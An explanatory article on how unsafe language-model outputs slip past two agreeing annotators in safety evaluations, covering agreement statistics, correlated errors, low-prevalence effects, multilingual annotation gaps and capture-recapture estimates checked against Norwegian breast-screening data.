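# Unsafe outputs that two annotators both mark safe: how shared false negatives arise, are estimated and affect multilingual safety rates

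## How an unsafe output passes two annotators unnoticed

To measure how safe a language model is, researchers send it prompts, many of them requests for help with something harmful, and calculate the share of its outputs that are unsafe. In many evaluations, two annotators independently mark each output safe or unsafe, and a third person settles their disagreements. If both annotators mark an unsafe output safe, there is no disagreement to settle, so nobody reads the output again and it counts as safe in the published rate.

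An unsafe output that two annotators both mark safe is a shared false negative. The term only makes sense relative to a better label, called the reference label, which researchers treat as correct when they count errors. It usually comes from an expert or a panel, whose own view of what is unsafe can be disputed. The outputs that both annotators marked safe, rightly or wrongly, make up the agreed-safe pool, which contains every shared false negative.

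### From guidelines to a published rate

Annotation begins with written guidelines. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark of language model safety in South Asian languages, gave its eighteen bilingual annotators guidelines that defined four labels (safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous) with examples. Schemes with more than two labels are common, but calculating a safety rate sorts the labels into two groups, those that add to the unsafe count and those that do not.

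Two annotators then label each output without seeing each other's answers. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this step in a test of agents that operate smartphones. Each of the two experts saw the user's instruction, the interaction history, the screenshot, the safety rules in force and the agent's output, but not the model's name, the reference labels, the automated scores or the other expert's judgements. Hiding the other expert's judgements matters because agreement is weak evidence if one expert could have copied the other.

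The two annotators' labels are then compared. Tang's two experts gave the same label to 86.1% of 158 representative outputs. In *SalamahBench*, a safety benchmark for Arabic (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026), two experts labeled 1,440 model responses as safe or unsafe and agreed on 1,236 of them, or 85.8%.

When the annotators disagree on an output, it goes to adjudication, where another person or panel sets the final label. Disagreement is usually the only adjudication trigger, the rule that decides which outputs are adjudicated. In SalamahBench, a third expert settled the 204 responses on which the two annotators disagreed. *RedVox* (2026), a study of speech models, used two native speakers for each language and sent every disagreement to a third rater. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark of AI tutoring systems, the two annotators first discussed their disagreements, and a senior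 researcher decided only those they could not resolve. Discussion reduces the third person's workload, but it still covers only outputs on which the annotators disagreed.

A medical study, *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), shows most clearly what an adjudicator has to work with. Two annotators answered questions about cancer patients' records, and a senior haematologist ruled on the answers that did not match. The haematologist worked in the same record interface as the annotators and saw both answers side by side, with each annotator's comments and chosen evidence. When the annotators agreed, their answer became the reference standard without adjudication. The error rates of people reading medical records do not transfer to safety labels, but the way cases are routed to the adjudicator does. An adjudicator in this position sees the contested cases in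 detail and never sees the ones that looked easy to both annotators.

Small changes to what triggers adjudication affect which outputs are reviewed again. Tang and colleagues let their experts flag a label as ambiguous, and flagged cases could also go to adjudication. A flag can send an output to adjudication if an annotator marked it safe with misgivings, but not if both annotators were confident it was safe. The number of safety labels also matters. The two SalamahBench annotators agreed on 85.8% of responses with two labels and 78.1% with three, so using disagreements on the three-label scale as the trigger would have sent 315 responses to the third expert instead of 204.

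The last step is calculating the published rates. The reported unsafe rate is the share of outputs labeled unsafe after adjudication, and the reported safety rate is the remaining share. In large evaluations, an LLM judge (a language model that labels outputs as safe or unsafe) often scores every output, and the researchers check the judge against adjudicated human labels on a sample. IndicSafe, SalamahBench and RedVox all used their human labels this way.

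### Why evaluations use pairs

One annotator may overlook something that another catches. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), which examines label errors in existing datasets rather than safety, gives some idea of how often. Two experts labelled each example separately, then discussed only those on which they disagreed. Of the labels that changed in the discussion, 69.3% went from 1 to 0, which the paper interprets as a sign that contradictions are hard to find and that not every annotator catches them at first. Harm in a long answer is plausibly similar, with the annotator who missed it changing their label once the other points to the passage.

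That is a good argument for a second annotator, but if a single expert often misses a flaw, two experts will sometimes both miss it. The discussion in that study covered only disagreements, so it didn't address flaws that both had missed.

Researchers do not read everything again because of the work involved. Abdelnasser and colleagues had 10,754 prompts to label in addition to the responses. Two experts labelled a random 500 of the prompts and agreed on whether the prompt was harmful 94.4% of the time, so the team gave each remaining prompt to a single annotator. This took 11,254 assignments, whereas labelling every prompt twice would have taken 21,508. Adjudicating disagreements adds much less work. For the 1,440 responses, it added 204 readings to the 2,880 that the two annotators had already done, or about 7%. A third reading of every response would have added 50%.

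### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two annotators label 1,000 outputs. They agree that 900 are safe and 60 are unsafe, and they disagree on the other 40. Each annotator marks 20 of those 40 unsafe.

| | B marks safe | B marks unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A marks safe** | 900 | 20 | 920 |
| **A marks unsafe** | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| **Total** | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

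An adjudicator reads the 40 split outputs and finds 25 of them unsafe. With the 60 that both annotators marked unsafe, that makes 85 unsafe outputs. The reported rates are therefore 8.5% unsafe and 91.5% safe.

Now suppose that 18 of the 900 agreed-safe outputs are unsafe by the reference label, and that the other final labels are all correct. The number of truly unsafe outputs is then 60 + 25 + 18 = 103, and the true unsafe rate is 10.3%. Two further rates describe the 18:

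- The **false omission rate** is the share of the agreed-safe pool that is in fact unsafe: 18 / 900, or 2%.
- The **shared false negative rate** is the share of all truly unsafe outputs that both annotators marked safe: 18 / 103, or 17.5%.

The same 18 outputs give a false omission rate of 2% and a shared false negative rate of more than one sixth, so the procedure can look careful or poor depending on which rate is reported. The false omission rate is easier to estimate because an audit sample (outputs drawn at random from the pool and labelled again) gives it directly. The shared false negative rate also requires a count of the unsafe outputs that the procedure found.

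The size of the pool connects them:

true unsafe rate = reported unsafe rate + (false omission rate × agreed-safe share of all outputs)

Here that is 8.5% + (2% × 90%) = 10.3%. Since the agreed-safe pool usually holds most of the data, even a small error rate there can leave more unsafe outputs undetected than the annotators found. The effect is largest for the models that look safest. A second invented model has 980 outputs in the agreed-safe pool, only 10 unsafe outputs after adjudication, and a reported unsafe rate of 1.0%. With the same false omission rate of 2%, the pool contains about 20 more unsafe outputs, so the true rate is close to 3%, about three times the reported rate. For the same reason, two languages with equal published rates may not be equally safe.

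The 18 unsafe outputs that both annotators missed also distort the evaluation of an LLM judge. A perfect judge would mark all 103 unsafe outputs, and no others, as unsafe. Measured against the adjudicated human labels, it would have 18 false alarms, and its precision (the share of its unsafe labels that the human labels confirm) would be 85 / 103, or 82.5%. A judge that missed the same 18 outputs but was otherwise correct would get a perfect score.

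### Stating the denominator

A third way to express the 18 is as 1.8% of all 1,000 outputs. "False negative rate" ordinarily means a share of the truly unsafe cases, but authors do not always use it that way, and a reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) reports a "false negative rate" of 9.6% for the LLM judge in its English and Hausa evaluation, which is 26 misses out of all 270 responses in the human check. The other figures in its validation table imply that about 195 of the 270 were unsafe, so the judge missed about 13% of the unsafe responses.

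Using the wrong denominator understates the rate more as unsafe outputs become rarer. In Said and Sani's sample, where most responses were unsafe, it understated the rate by about a quarter. In the invented example, where about one output in ten is unsafe, it reduces the rate from 17.5% to 1.8%.

### What Cohen's kappa leaves out

Evaluations that use two annotators usually publish a measure of their agreement, most often Cohen's kappa. Raw agreement flatters annotators when one label is very common, because two people who marked nearly everything safe without reading it would agree most of the time. Kappa subtracts the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label:

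κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, the annotators agree on 960 of 1,000 outputs, so observed agreement is 0.96. Each marks 8% of outputs unsafe and 92% safe. If they assigned those labels at random, they would both say unsafe 0.08 × 0.08 of the time and both say safe 0.92 × 0.92 of the time, for a chance agreement of 0.853. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or about 0.73. Abdelnasser and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.714 on response safety and called it strong agreement, which fairly describes how consistent the two annotators were.

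That calculation does not use the number 18. Kappa is computed only from the two-by-two table of the annotators' labels, and the table would be the same however many of the 900 outputs they both marked safe were actually unsafe.

| Unsafe outputs among the 900 | False omission rate | True unsafe rate | Shared false negative rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 8.5% | 0% | 0.73 |
| 18 | 2% | 10.3% | 17.5% | 0.73 |
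| 45 | 5% | 13.0% | 34.6% | 0.73 |
| 90 | 10% | 17.5% | 51.4% | 0.73 |

In the bottom row, the annotators jointly missed more than half of the unsafe outputs, yet their agreement is the same as in the top row, where they jointly missed none.

Kappa can even rise as the labels get worse. In the case with 18 shared false negatives, if both annotators had also missed ten of the unsafe outputs they split on, the agreed-safe pool would grow to 910 and the splits would shrink to 30. If those splits again divided evenly, kappa would rise to 0.78. The reported unsafe rate would fall to 7.5% while the true rate stayed at 10.3%, and the shared false negative rate would climb from 17.5% to 27.2%. Someone who saw only the published figures would conclude that the model was safer and the annotation more reliable.

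Some studies prefer Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement in a way that gives a lower value when one label is rare. In the example, chance agreement is 0.15 for AC1 and 0.85 for kappa. AC1 therefore stays high when two annotators agree on a lopsided set of labels, and is 0.95 in the example.

SalamahBench shows how far apart kappa and AC1 can be. Its annotators also recorded which variety of Arabic each response was in, and they agreed 98.1% of the time because the great majority were in Modern Standard Arabic. Kappa for that label was only 0.419, while AC1 was 0.981. On the safety label, where the annotators used safe and unsafe about equally often, kappa was 0.714 and AC1 was 0.721. RedVox reports AC1 because it is robust to imbalance between labels. That is a sensible reason to choose it over kappa, but AC1 is also computed from the annotators' labels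 alone, and it would be 0.95 in every row of the table above.

In the example, the two annotators miss the same unsafe output about twice as often as they would if their errors were unrelated. Suppose that, of the 25 unsafe outputs on which they split, one annotator missed 12 and the other missed 13. Adding the 18 that both missed gives each annotator about 30 misses among the 103 unsafe outputs, or roughly 30%. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss 30% of 30%, which is 9%, or about nine outputs instead of 18. Errors that fall on the same outputs more often than the annotators' separate error rates predict are called correlated errors.

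## Why separate annotators miss the same content: a study in which all readers saw the same cut text

Two annotators who never speak to each other can still make correlated errors, for instance when both read the same incomplete text. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (Wang and Sang, 2026) documents a case of this, though its subject was not safety. Language models can call external tools, such as a program that runs tests on code, by writing a request in a set format. Wang and Sang found that the software around a model can report no tool calls even when the model's outputs contain text that looks like one. They counted these outputs with an automatic classifier and checked it by having people read a sample and decide whether each output contained a call.

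A tool call in this study is like a harmful passage in a safety evaluation because a reader has to find it in a long output. We can't estimate how often people overlook harm from how often they overlook tool calls, but cutting the text has the same effect in both cases.

### Two limits on what the annotators could read

Wang and Sang sampled 98 outputs: 40 that the classifier had marked as calls, 28 that came close and 30 that showed no sign of one, so borderline cases were over-represented. Both annotators followed the same written rules, and neither saw the classifier's labels or the other annotator's.

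The first annotator saw at most the first 2,400 characters of each output. The second annotator read all the stored text, but the researchers had stored at most 4,000 characters of each output, and 10 of the 98 outputs reached that limit.

Kappa was 0.736 across the 97 outputs with complete labels from both annotators. The annotators had read exactly the same text for 62 of these outputs and agreed on 61 of them, for a kappa of 0.967. They agreed on only 24 of the other 35.

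The 62 outputs behind the 0.967 all fit within 2,400 characters, so both annotators read them to the end and a shared cut does not explain the figure. Short outputs are also easier to label. Length led to misses even where the evidence was visible. In 12 cases the classifier found a call that the first annotator had missed. Wang and Sang attribute 11 of these to reading order: the call came after a block of Python code, and the annotator took the code for the model's answer and stopped reading. In the twelfth, the call began at character 2,585, beyond the end of the annotator's copy.

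The shared cut was the 4,000-character limit. Wang and Sang point out that a call beyond it was invisible to both annotators and to the classifier. If a model wrote its call at character 4,500, both annotators would agree, correctly, that the text in front of them contained no call. The 2,400-character limit affected only one annotator, so it could cause a disagreement.

Adjudication could not have recovered the lost text either. Wang and Sang sent a third person the 15 outputs on which the two annotators and the classifier did not all agree, and kept the existing labels for the other 83. The third person read the same cut text, so even a review of all 98 outputs would have missed any call past character 4,000.

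An earlier round of adjudication had a different flaw, because it covered only the 13 outputs on which the first annotator disagreed with the classifier. Ten labels changed, all towards the classifier, and kappa between the first annotator and the classifier rose from 0.713 to 0.936. Wang and Sang did not accept the higher figure as a measure of reliability, because reviewing only those disagreements could only raise agreement. In the later round, which covered any disagreement among the three, the adjudicator disagreed with the classifier on 6 of 15 outputs.

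All ten outputs that reached the storage limit came from the largest of the five models compared. A character limit in a safety evaluation could similarly affect languages unevenly, because the same answer takes more characters in some than in others. More of the text would then go unread in the languages that need more characters, which could make their safety rates look better even if their outputs were no safer.

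### When some outputs are hard for everyone

Text that nobody can see is an extreme case, because every annotator is certain to miss what it contains. More often, some unsafe outputs are simply easier to miss than others. Let p be the chance that an annotator misses a particular unsafe output. If two annotators have the same p for that output and do not influence each other, the chance that both miss it is p². Averaged over all unsafe outputs, this gives:

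chance that both miss = (mean of p)² + variance of p

The first term is the expected rate of shared misses if every unsafe output were equally easy to miss. The second term is never negative, so any variation in how easy outputs are to miss adds shared misses.

Suppose that 90% of unsafe outputs are easy to spot and 10% are hard (the numbers are again invented):

| Unsafe outputs | Share of the total | One annotator misses | Both annotators miss |
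|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Hard | 10% | 90% | 81% |
| All | 100% | 13.5% | 8.3% |

If the annotators' misses were independent, both would miss 1.8% of unsafe outputs (13.5% of 13.5%). The true figure is 8.3%, more than four times as high. Out of 1,000 unsafe outputs, both annotators would miss about 83, including 81 of the 100 hard ones. Methods that estimate misses from the labels alone often assume independence, so here they would greatly underestimate the number of shared misses.

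A third annotator who finds the same outputs hard would barely help. All three would miss 7.3% of the unsafe outputs, compared with about 0.2% if their misses were independent. An annotator who finds different outputs hard would help much more. The chance that two annotators both miss an unsafe output is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of their miss rates across outputs, which can be negative. Suppose one annotator misses 90% of one tenth of the unsafe outputs, the second misses 90% of a different tenth, and each misses 5% of the rest. Each still misses 13.5% overall, but only 1.1% of the unsafe outputs are missed by both.

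Psychologists have seen the same pattern in visual search, where people look for a target among distracting items. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, participants searched the same displays twice. When a display held two targets of the same kind, they missed a target both times in 4.8% of cases, as expected if misses were random. When the two targets differed in kind, double misses rose to 17.8%. Participants missed the same target both times in 12.8% of these displays, compared with the 6.8% expected from random misses. The experiment compares people with themselves, so it supports the idea that some targets are persistently hard to find but does not measure how much two people share that difficulty.

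In some other tasks, misses are largely random. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, describe searches for a letter T among Ls, in which people reliably miss 5 to 10% of targets, but missing a target once tends not to change the chance of missing it again. A second reader would catch most such errors. However, the Ts are highly uniform targets, while model outputs differ in length, subject and how openly they state anything harmful, so safety annotation is probably closer to the displays with unlike targets.

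### The low-prevalence effect

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets appear less often, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), participants looked for a target that appeared in 50%, 10% or 1% of searches. They missed 7% of targets at 50% prevalence, 16% at 10% and 30% at 1%, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*.

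When unsafe outputs are rare, shared misses can increase even if all outputs are equally hard to judge, because rarity affects both annotators. If each annotator's miss rate rises from 7% to 30%, the chance that both miss an unsafe output rises from 0.5% to 9%. Variation in difficulty between outputs would raise it further.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. It separated sensitivity, which is how well people can tell targets from everything else, from the criterion, which is how much evidence people require before they report a target. At low prevalence, the criterion became much stricter (a standardised difference of 1.80), but sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may reflect publication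 bias, so the true effect could be smaller than the average.

Expertise does not seem to remove the effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport security officers. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that radiologists missed a larger share of cancers in routine breast screening, where about 1% of cases had cancer during the study, than when they read a test set in which cancer was common.

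Adding a second searcher has not worked well either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and other colleagues later tried, including having two people search together. The only remedy that raised detection of rare targets was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms.

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect in annotation. Students judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells. When 10% of the images were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of those on average. A majority vote among seven students appeared to do even worse than a single student, because when the typical annotator is wrong more than half the time, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely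 to win. When 25% were cancerous, the majority vote did better than individuals. Under the formula above, two annotators who each miss 51.1% of the cancerous cells would both miss at least 26% of them.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a commercial platform for annotating medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images to be labelled. The platform mixed in images with known answers to give annotators feedback. When 20% of these feedback images were cancerous, individuals missed roughly 35 to 40% of the cancerous cells, and a majority vote of nine people still missed 28%. When half of the feedback images were cancerous, annotators missed fewer cancerous cells and raised more false alarms, even though the images to be labelled were the same.

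Haste may explain some misses of rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that misses in such searches are easy to reduce. Annotators can usually take their time, which is encouraging, but the DiagnosUs annotators had no time limit on any image and still missed more than a third of the cancerous cells.

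It is less clear that the effect carries over to safety labels. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people received feedback after every trial, which annotators in a typical paired evaluation do not get. They also describe the opposite effect in experiments where people sorted items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people stretched it to include more borderline items. Safety annotators who rarely see unsafe outputs might do the same and so miss fewer of them.

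On the other hand, the students in Epping's experiment received no feedback during the main task and still showed the low-prevalence effect. The researchers had told them what proportion of the images was cancerous. Perhaps the effect depends on how common people believe the target to be, whether they learn this from feedback or from instructions. If so, annotators who have heard that a model is very safe could miss more of its unsafe outputs than annotators who expect such outputs to be common.

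The overall unsafe rate may also hide how rare a particular harm is. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. When an item appeared more than 1% of the time, players spotted it in 92% of cases, but when it appeared less than 0.15% of the time, they spotted it in only 27%. Similarly, if a set of outputs contains many insults but only one or two instructions for self-harm, annotators who are used to finding insults might overlook the instructions.

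### Guidelines, expertise and fatigue

The evidence for the next three causes is weaker. Each could plausibly make two annotators miss the same output, but the studies here do not measure how often that happens.

When guidelines leave out a harm, annotators who follow them carefully will all mark it safe. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for seven Southeast Asian languages and English, took its definitions of safe and unsafe from earlier work and added a rule that text must be appropriate to the country's traditions and regulations. Two annotators using only the earlier definitions would both have marked an output safe if it broke only the new rule. Labelling the same outputs with and without the rule would measure its effect.

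An explicit rule can have a similar effect. The same guidelines told annotators always to label a refusal as safe. This is reasonable for real refusals, but some outputs open with a refusal and then give the requested help anyway. Two annotators who stop reading at the refusal, much as the first annotator in Wang and Sang's study stopped at the Python code, would both mark such an output safe.

Some harms are visible only to people who know the subject. The harm categories in SEA-SafeguardBench include specialised medical, legal and financial advice, as well as misinformation that is verifiably false. Two annotators without medical training could both accept a dangerous dose because the answer was fluent and sounded confident. A second annotator with the same background would add little protection because, as the formula shows, the same outputs are hard for both.

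Fatigue and inattention arise in the annotator, not the output. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) recorded how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for targets that were present either 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most misses of rare targets to these lapses. Two people's attention usually lapses at different moments, so inattention mainly raises each annotator's own miss rate. It can produce correlated errors if both annotators read the outputs in the same order and are tired by the end. Giving each annotator a different order would prevent this with little effort.

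### Dialect, translation and local knowledge

Most of the causes above can arise in any language. Others depend on whether the annotators know the variety of the language and whether they are reading the original text.

Even fluent speakers can miss a harm that is expressed through dialect, slang or local references. An insult in one city may be an ordinary word in another, and readers may recognize a threat only if they know what happened at a certain place. If neither annotator has that knowledge, both will probably mark the output safe.

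*Think Outside the Data* (2025) studied automated moderation in low-resource languages, which have little digital text and few language tools. It found that technology companies try to assign content to moderators who know the language, but often fail because their tools for identifying low-resource languages are poor. Participants also thought that companies understood too little about local norms and linguistic nuance. When the same faulty tool assigns both annotators, using two does not make it more likely that one will understand the text.

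*Think Outside the Data* also describes researchers who used sentiment and toxicity tools to find negative content first, so that people had less to label. If the tools do not detect a local slur, the text that contains it may never reach an annotator. The harm would then go uncounted, as it did beyond the 4,000-character limit, but this would not be a shared false negative because nobody marked the text safe.

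Translation can remove evidence in the same way. If a translation softens a threat or turns a slur into a neutral word, every annotator who reads only the translation sees a harmless version. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 20 datasets that covered Hausa, Swahili or French. They traced some content that its creators had described as native-authored back to machine translation from English. In one project that used the same steps for Hausa and Swahili, the Swahili translations comfortably met its own quality threshold, but the Hausa ones fell below it. Equally careful annotators working from those translations would have had a worse text to judge in Hausa.

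The audit also found that datasets tended to omit agreement figures for their lowest-resource languages, sometimes for good reasons such as sparing annotators long exposure to abuse. Neither Hausa nor Swahili had any native-language material on self-harm or sexual content. Onuoha and colleagues show that the conditions for shared misses are common in these languages, but did not count the misses.

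It helps to show annotators the original text alongside the translation, because they then have a chance to notice that the translation has lost something. For part of SEA-SafeguardBench, Tasawong and colleagues machine-translated existing English prompts and responses, then had bilingual annotators compare each translation with the original and edit it.

### Who the annotators are

A small pool of similar annotators may find the same outputs hard to judge. Tasawong and colleagues hired 50 annotators for SEA-SafeguardBench, all undergraduate or master's students at a top university in Southeast Asia.

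| Language | Annotators |
|---|---|
| Thai | 15 |
| Indonesian | 9 |
| Burmese | 6 |
| Malay | 6 |
| Tamil | 6 |
| Vietnamese | 5 |
| Filipino | 3 |

Each step of recruitment narrowed the pool. The annotators had passed an English test to enter university, which excludes people who speak only their own language. They then labelled and translated ten trial samples. The researchers checked these by hand and kept only the annotators whose work they judged correct. The pay was $18 an hour, which was higher than usual, and it covered the trial even for those who failed. Checking the trial labels is sensible quality control, but it may also exclude people who see harm where the researchers do not.

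Four annotators labelled each prompt and response about things people should not do in each country, and the majority decided the label. Items usually had two annotators, so four is an increase, but this is hard to reconcile with the Filipino pool, which had only three people. Four students will catch more careless errors than two, but they may be no better at recognising, for example, an insult used mainly against farm workers.

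None of this proves that the students shared a blind spot. They disagreed more on culturally specific content than on general topics, for instance over whether criticism of the Thai royal family was safe. Tasawong and colleagues created a "sensitive" label for such cases. Even so, other speakers of the language might have objected to outputs that every student accepted.

A more demographically varied pool of annotators would not necessarily do better either. *Who and What?* (2026) analysed individual annotators' labels in four datasets of harmful language. It concluded that people's attitudes to the specific item, which reflect their own experience, may explain more of the variation in labels than broad characteristics such as gender. It still recommends having many women of different backgrounds label slurs aimed at women, because they are more likely to have the relevant experience. By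 the same reasoning, a second annotator for SEA-SafeguardBench would add most by knowing people, places or dialects that the first does not. To find out whether the students all missed the same unsafe content, researchers would need to have speakers from outside the university relabel some of the outputs that all the students marked safe.

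## Estimating misses from the labels alone: a test on Norwegian breast screening

Capture-recapture estimates how many unsafe outputs two annotators both missed, using only the labels they have already given. It takes less work than the obvious method, which is to read the agreed-safe pool again. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2013) traces capture-recapture to 1896, when Petersen estimated how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord. The same reasoning works for any search by two people, such as two researchers looking for relevant papers in a database.

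### The two-reader formula

Suppose annotators A and B look for unsafe outputs independently. If A also found 80% of the unsafe outputs that B found, A probably finds about 80% of all unsafe outputs, including those that B missed.

Let m be the number of unsafe outputs that both found, a the number that only A found and b the number that only B found. A found m of the m + b outputs that B found, so A's detection rate is about m / (m + b). Dividing A's total, m + a, by that rate estimates the number of unsafe outputs:

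total = (m + a)(m + b) / m = m + a + b + (a × b) / m

The first three terms on the right are the outputs that at least one annotator found. The last term is therefore the number that both missed:

missed by both = (found only by A × found only by B) / found by both

This estimate assumes that A is as likely to find the outputs that B missed as the ones that B found, and that every output counted as found is really unsafe.

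In the invented example of 1,000 outputs, both annotators marked 60 outputs unsafe, and the adjudicator confirmed that 25 of the 40 they disagreed on were unsafe. That is about 12.5 for each annotator, so the formula gives 12.5 × 12.5 / 60, or about 2.6 shared misses, compared with the 18 assumed in the example. Using all 40 disagreements without adjudication would give 20 × 20 / 60, or about 6.7, which is closer to 18 only because it counts false alarms as unsafe outputs.

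The estimate is too low because the unsafe outputs that B found are easier to spot than average. A marked about 83% of them unsafe, but only about 70% of all 103 unsafe outputs.

Chance does not explain the gap. Webster and Kemp show that the simple formula can mislead when the counts are small. For instance, it gives zero whenever one annotator found nothing that the other missed, although both may have missed something. Their corrected average is (a + 1)(b + 1) / (m − 2), which gives 3.1 in the example, with a standard deviation of 2.2. The assumed 18 is more than six standard deviations higher. The standard deviation accounts for chance in which unsafe outputs each annotator found, but its calculation still assumes that all unsafe outputs are equally easy to find.

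The earlier example with easy and hard outputs shows how much this matters. Each annotator missed 5% of 900 easy unsafe outputs and 90% of 100 hard ones:

| Unsafe outputs | Both find | Only A finds | Only B finds | Both miss | Formula's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (900) | 812 | 43 | 43 | 2 | 2 |
| Hard (100) | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 81 |
| All (1,000) | 813 | 52 | 52 | 83 | 3 |

The formula is right for each group but badly wrong when the two are combined. Researchers could apply it separately to long and short outputs, for example, which would help if length made outputs hard. But the labels don't show which outputs were hard, and the estimate for the hard group depends on a single output that both annotators happened to find.

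### Later diagnoses in BreastScreen Norway

Testing the formula on real data requires some way of learning about the misses. Cancer screening provides one, because some cancers that radiologists miss cause symptoms later or show up at the next screening.

*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) analysed the examinations of 487,118 women in Norway's national screening programme. Two radiologists independently scored each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious). If either gave a score of 2 or more, a consensus meeting decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. This trigger is broader than in most safety evaluations because it includes examinations that both radiologists flagged. If both gave a 1, the result was negative without any discussion, as happens with outputs that two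 annotators both mark safe.

Recalls led to 3,024 cancer diagnoses. Both radiologists had flagged 2,327 of these cancers, and only one had flagged the other 697. The formula gives its highest estimate when the 697 are split equally between first and second readers, so it predicts at most 348.5 × 348.5 / 2,327, or about 52 cancers that both missed. This prediction and the ones below come from putting Martiniussen and colleagues' counts into the formula, and they did not make these predictions themselves.

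The programme followed the women for two years and recorded 911 interval cancers, cancers diagnosed between one screening and the next. In 117 of these, at least one radiologist had flagged the examination but the consensus meeting had dismissed it. The radiologists had split on 97 of the 117 and had both flagged the other 20. Adding the 117 to the cancers found raises the prediction to about 67. Another 59 interval cancers followed a recall that had found no cancer. Even if the radiologists had split on all 59, the prediction would be no more than 78.

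The remaining 735 interval cancers had two negative readings, 11 times the prediction of 67.

After adjudication, most of the remaining interval cancers were among women whose examinations both radiologists had considered normal, rather than those whose examinations the consensus meeting had dismissed. About 1.7 per 1,000 of the roughly 437,000 agreed-negative examinations preceded an interval cancer, compared with about 3.9 per 1,000 of the 30,242 dismissed examinations. Despite its lower rate, the agreed-negative group was so much larger that it accounted for six times as many interval cancers.

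### How many of the cancers were visible?

The main objection to this comparison is that many of the 735 cancers may not have been visible at screening. A tumour that appeared or grew afterwards is not something the radiologists missed, so it should not count against the formula.

*True and missed interval cancer in organized mammographic screening* (2021) estimates the share of interval cancers that were visible on earlier screening images. Panels of five radiologists reviewed 1,010 interval cancers from the Norwegian programme. They first located the tumour on the images taken at diagnosis, then looked for it on the earlier screening images. They found obvious signs in 24% of cases and minor or non-specific signs in 28%. In the other 48%, the tumour was not visible at screening or did not show on a mammogram even at diagnosis.

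If 24% of the 735 cancers were obvious in the same way, the two radiologists jointly missed about 179, which is still 2.7 times the prediction. The formula would be right only if about 9% of the 735 had been visible.

The 24% figure may be too high. Reviewers who know where a tumour is will notice signs they would otherwise miss, and according to the review itself, its design yields the highest share of missed cancers. The sample also gave extra weight to small centres, because the target was 75 interval cancers from each centre regardless of size (Tsuruda, Hovda and colleagues, 2020, *Survival among women diagnosed with screen-detected or interval breast cancer*).

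*Breast cancer missed at screening* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2023) found that at least one radiologist had originally flagged 21% of the interval cancers that reviewers classed as missed, compared with 8% of those classed as true negatives. This also suggests that the visible share is probably a little lower among cancers with two negative readings than among interval cancers in general.

Blinded reviews reduce the effect of hindsight because the radiologists do not know which women later had cancer. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* summarises several, including a review of 692 interval cancers in Wales that classed 17.7% as missed. In an Italian review of 130 interval cancers, three radiologists read the images mixed with normal ones. A cancer counted as missed if more than one of them would have recalled the woman, and 22% met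 that criterion.

Other estimates are lower. Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, cite a systematic review in which the missed share ranged from 4% to 40%, depending on the method. Applied to the 735 cancers, some of these figures give:

| Basis for the visible share | Share | Cancers both missed | Ratio to the predicted 67 |
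|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest figure in the systematic review | 4% | 29 | 0.4 |
| Blinded review in Wales | 17.7% | 130 | 1.9 |
| Blinded review in Italy | 22% | 162 | 2.4 |
| Norwegian review, obvious signs only | 24% | 179 | 2.7 |
| Norwegian review, including minor signs | 53% | 386 | 5.8 |

Even when blinded, radiologists who expect to find cancer may flag too many examinations. In *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, at least two of five blinded radiologists flagged only 2 of 19 examinations that preceded an interval cancer, but 43 of 90 negative examinations. With so many negative examinations flagged, a flag on an earlier image is weak evidence that the cancer was visible.

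Counting interval cancers also leaves out some misses. A slow-growing tumour may cause no symptoms before the next screening, when radiologists may find it. Martiniussen and colleagues recorded 2,016 cancers found at the next screening, of which 1,650 had received two negative readings at the previous one. Hovda, Tsuruda and colleagues (2020), in *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer*, reviewed 1,225 such cancers and classed 22% as obvious on the earlier images. If the same share applies to the 1,650, the radiologists missed about 360 more cancers, bringing the total to roughly 540.

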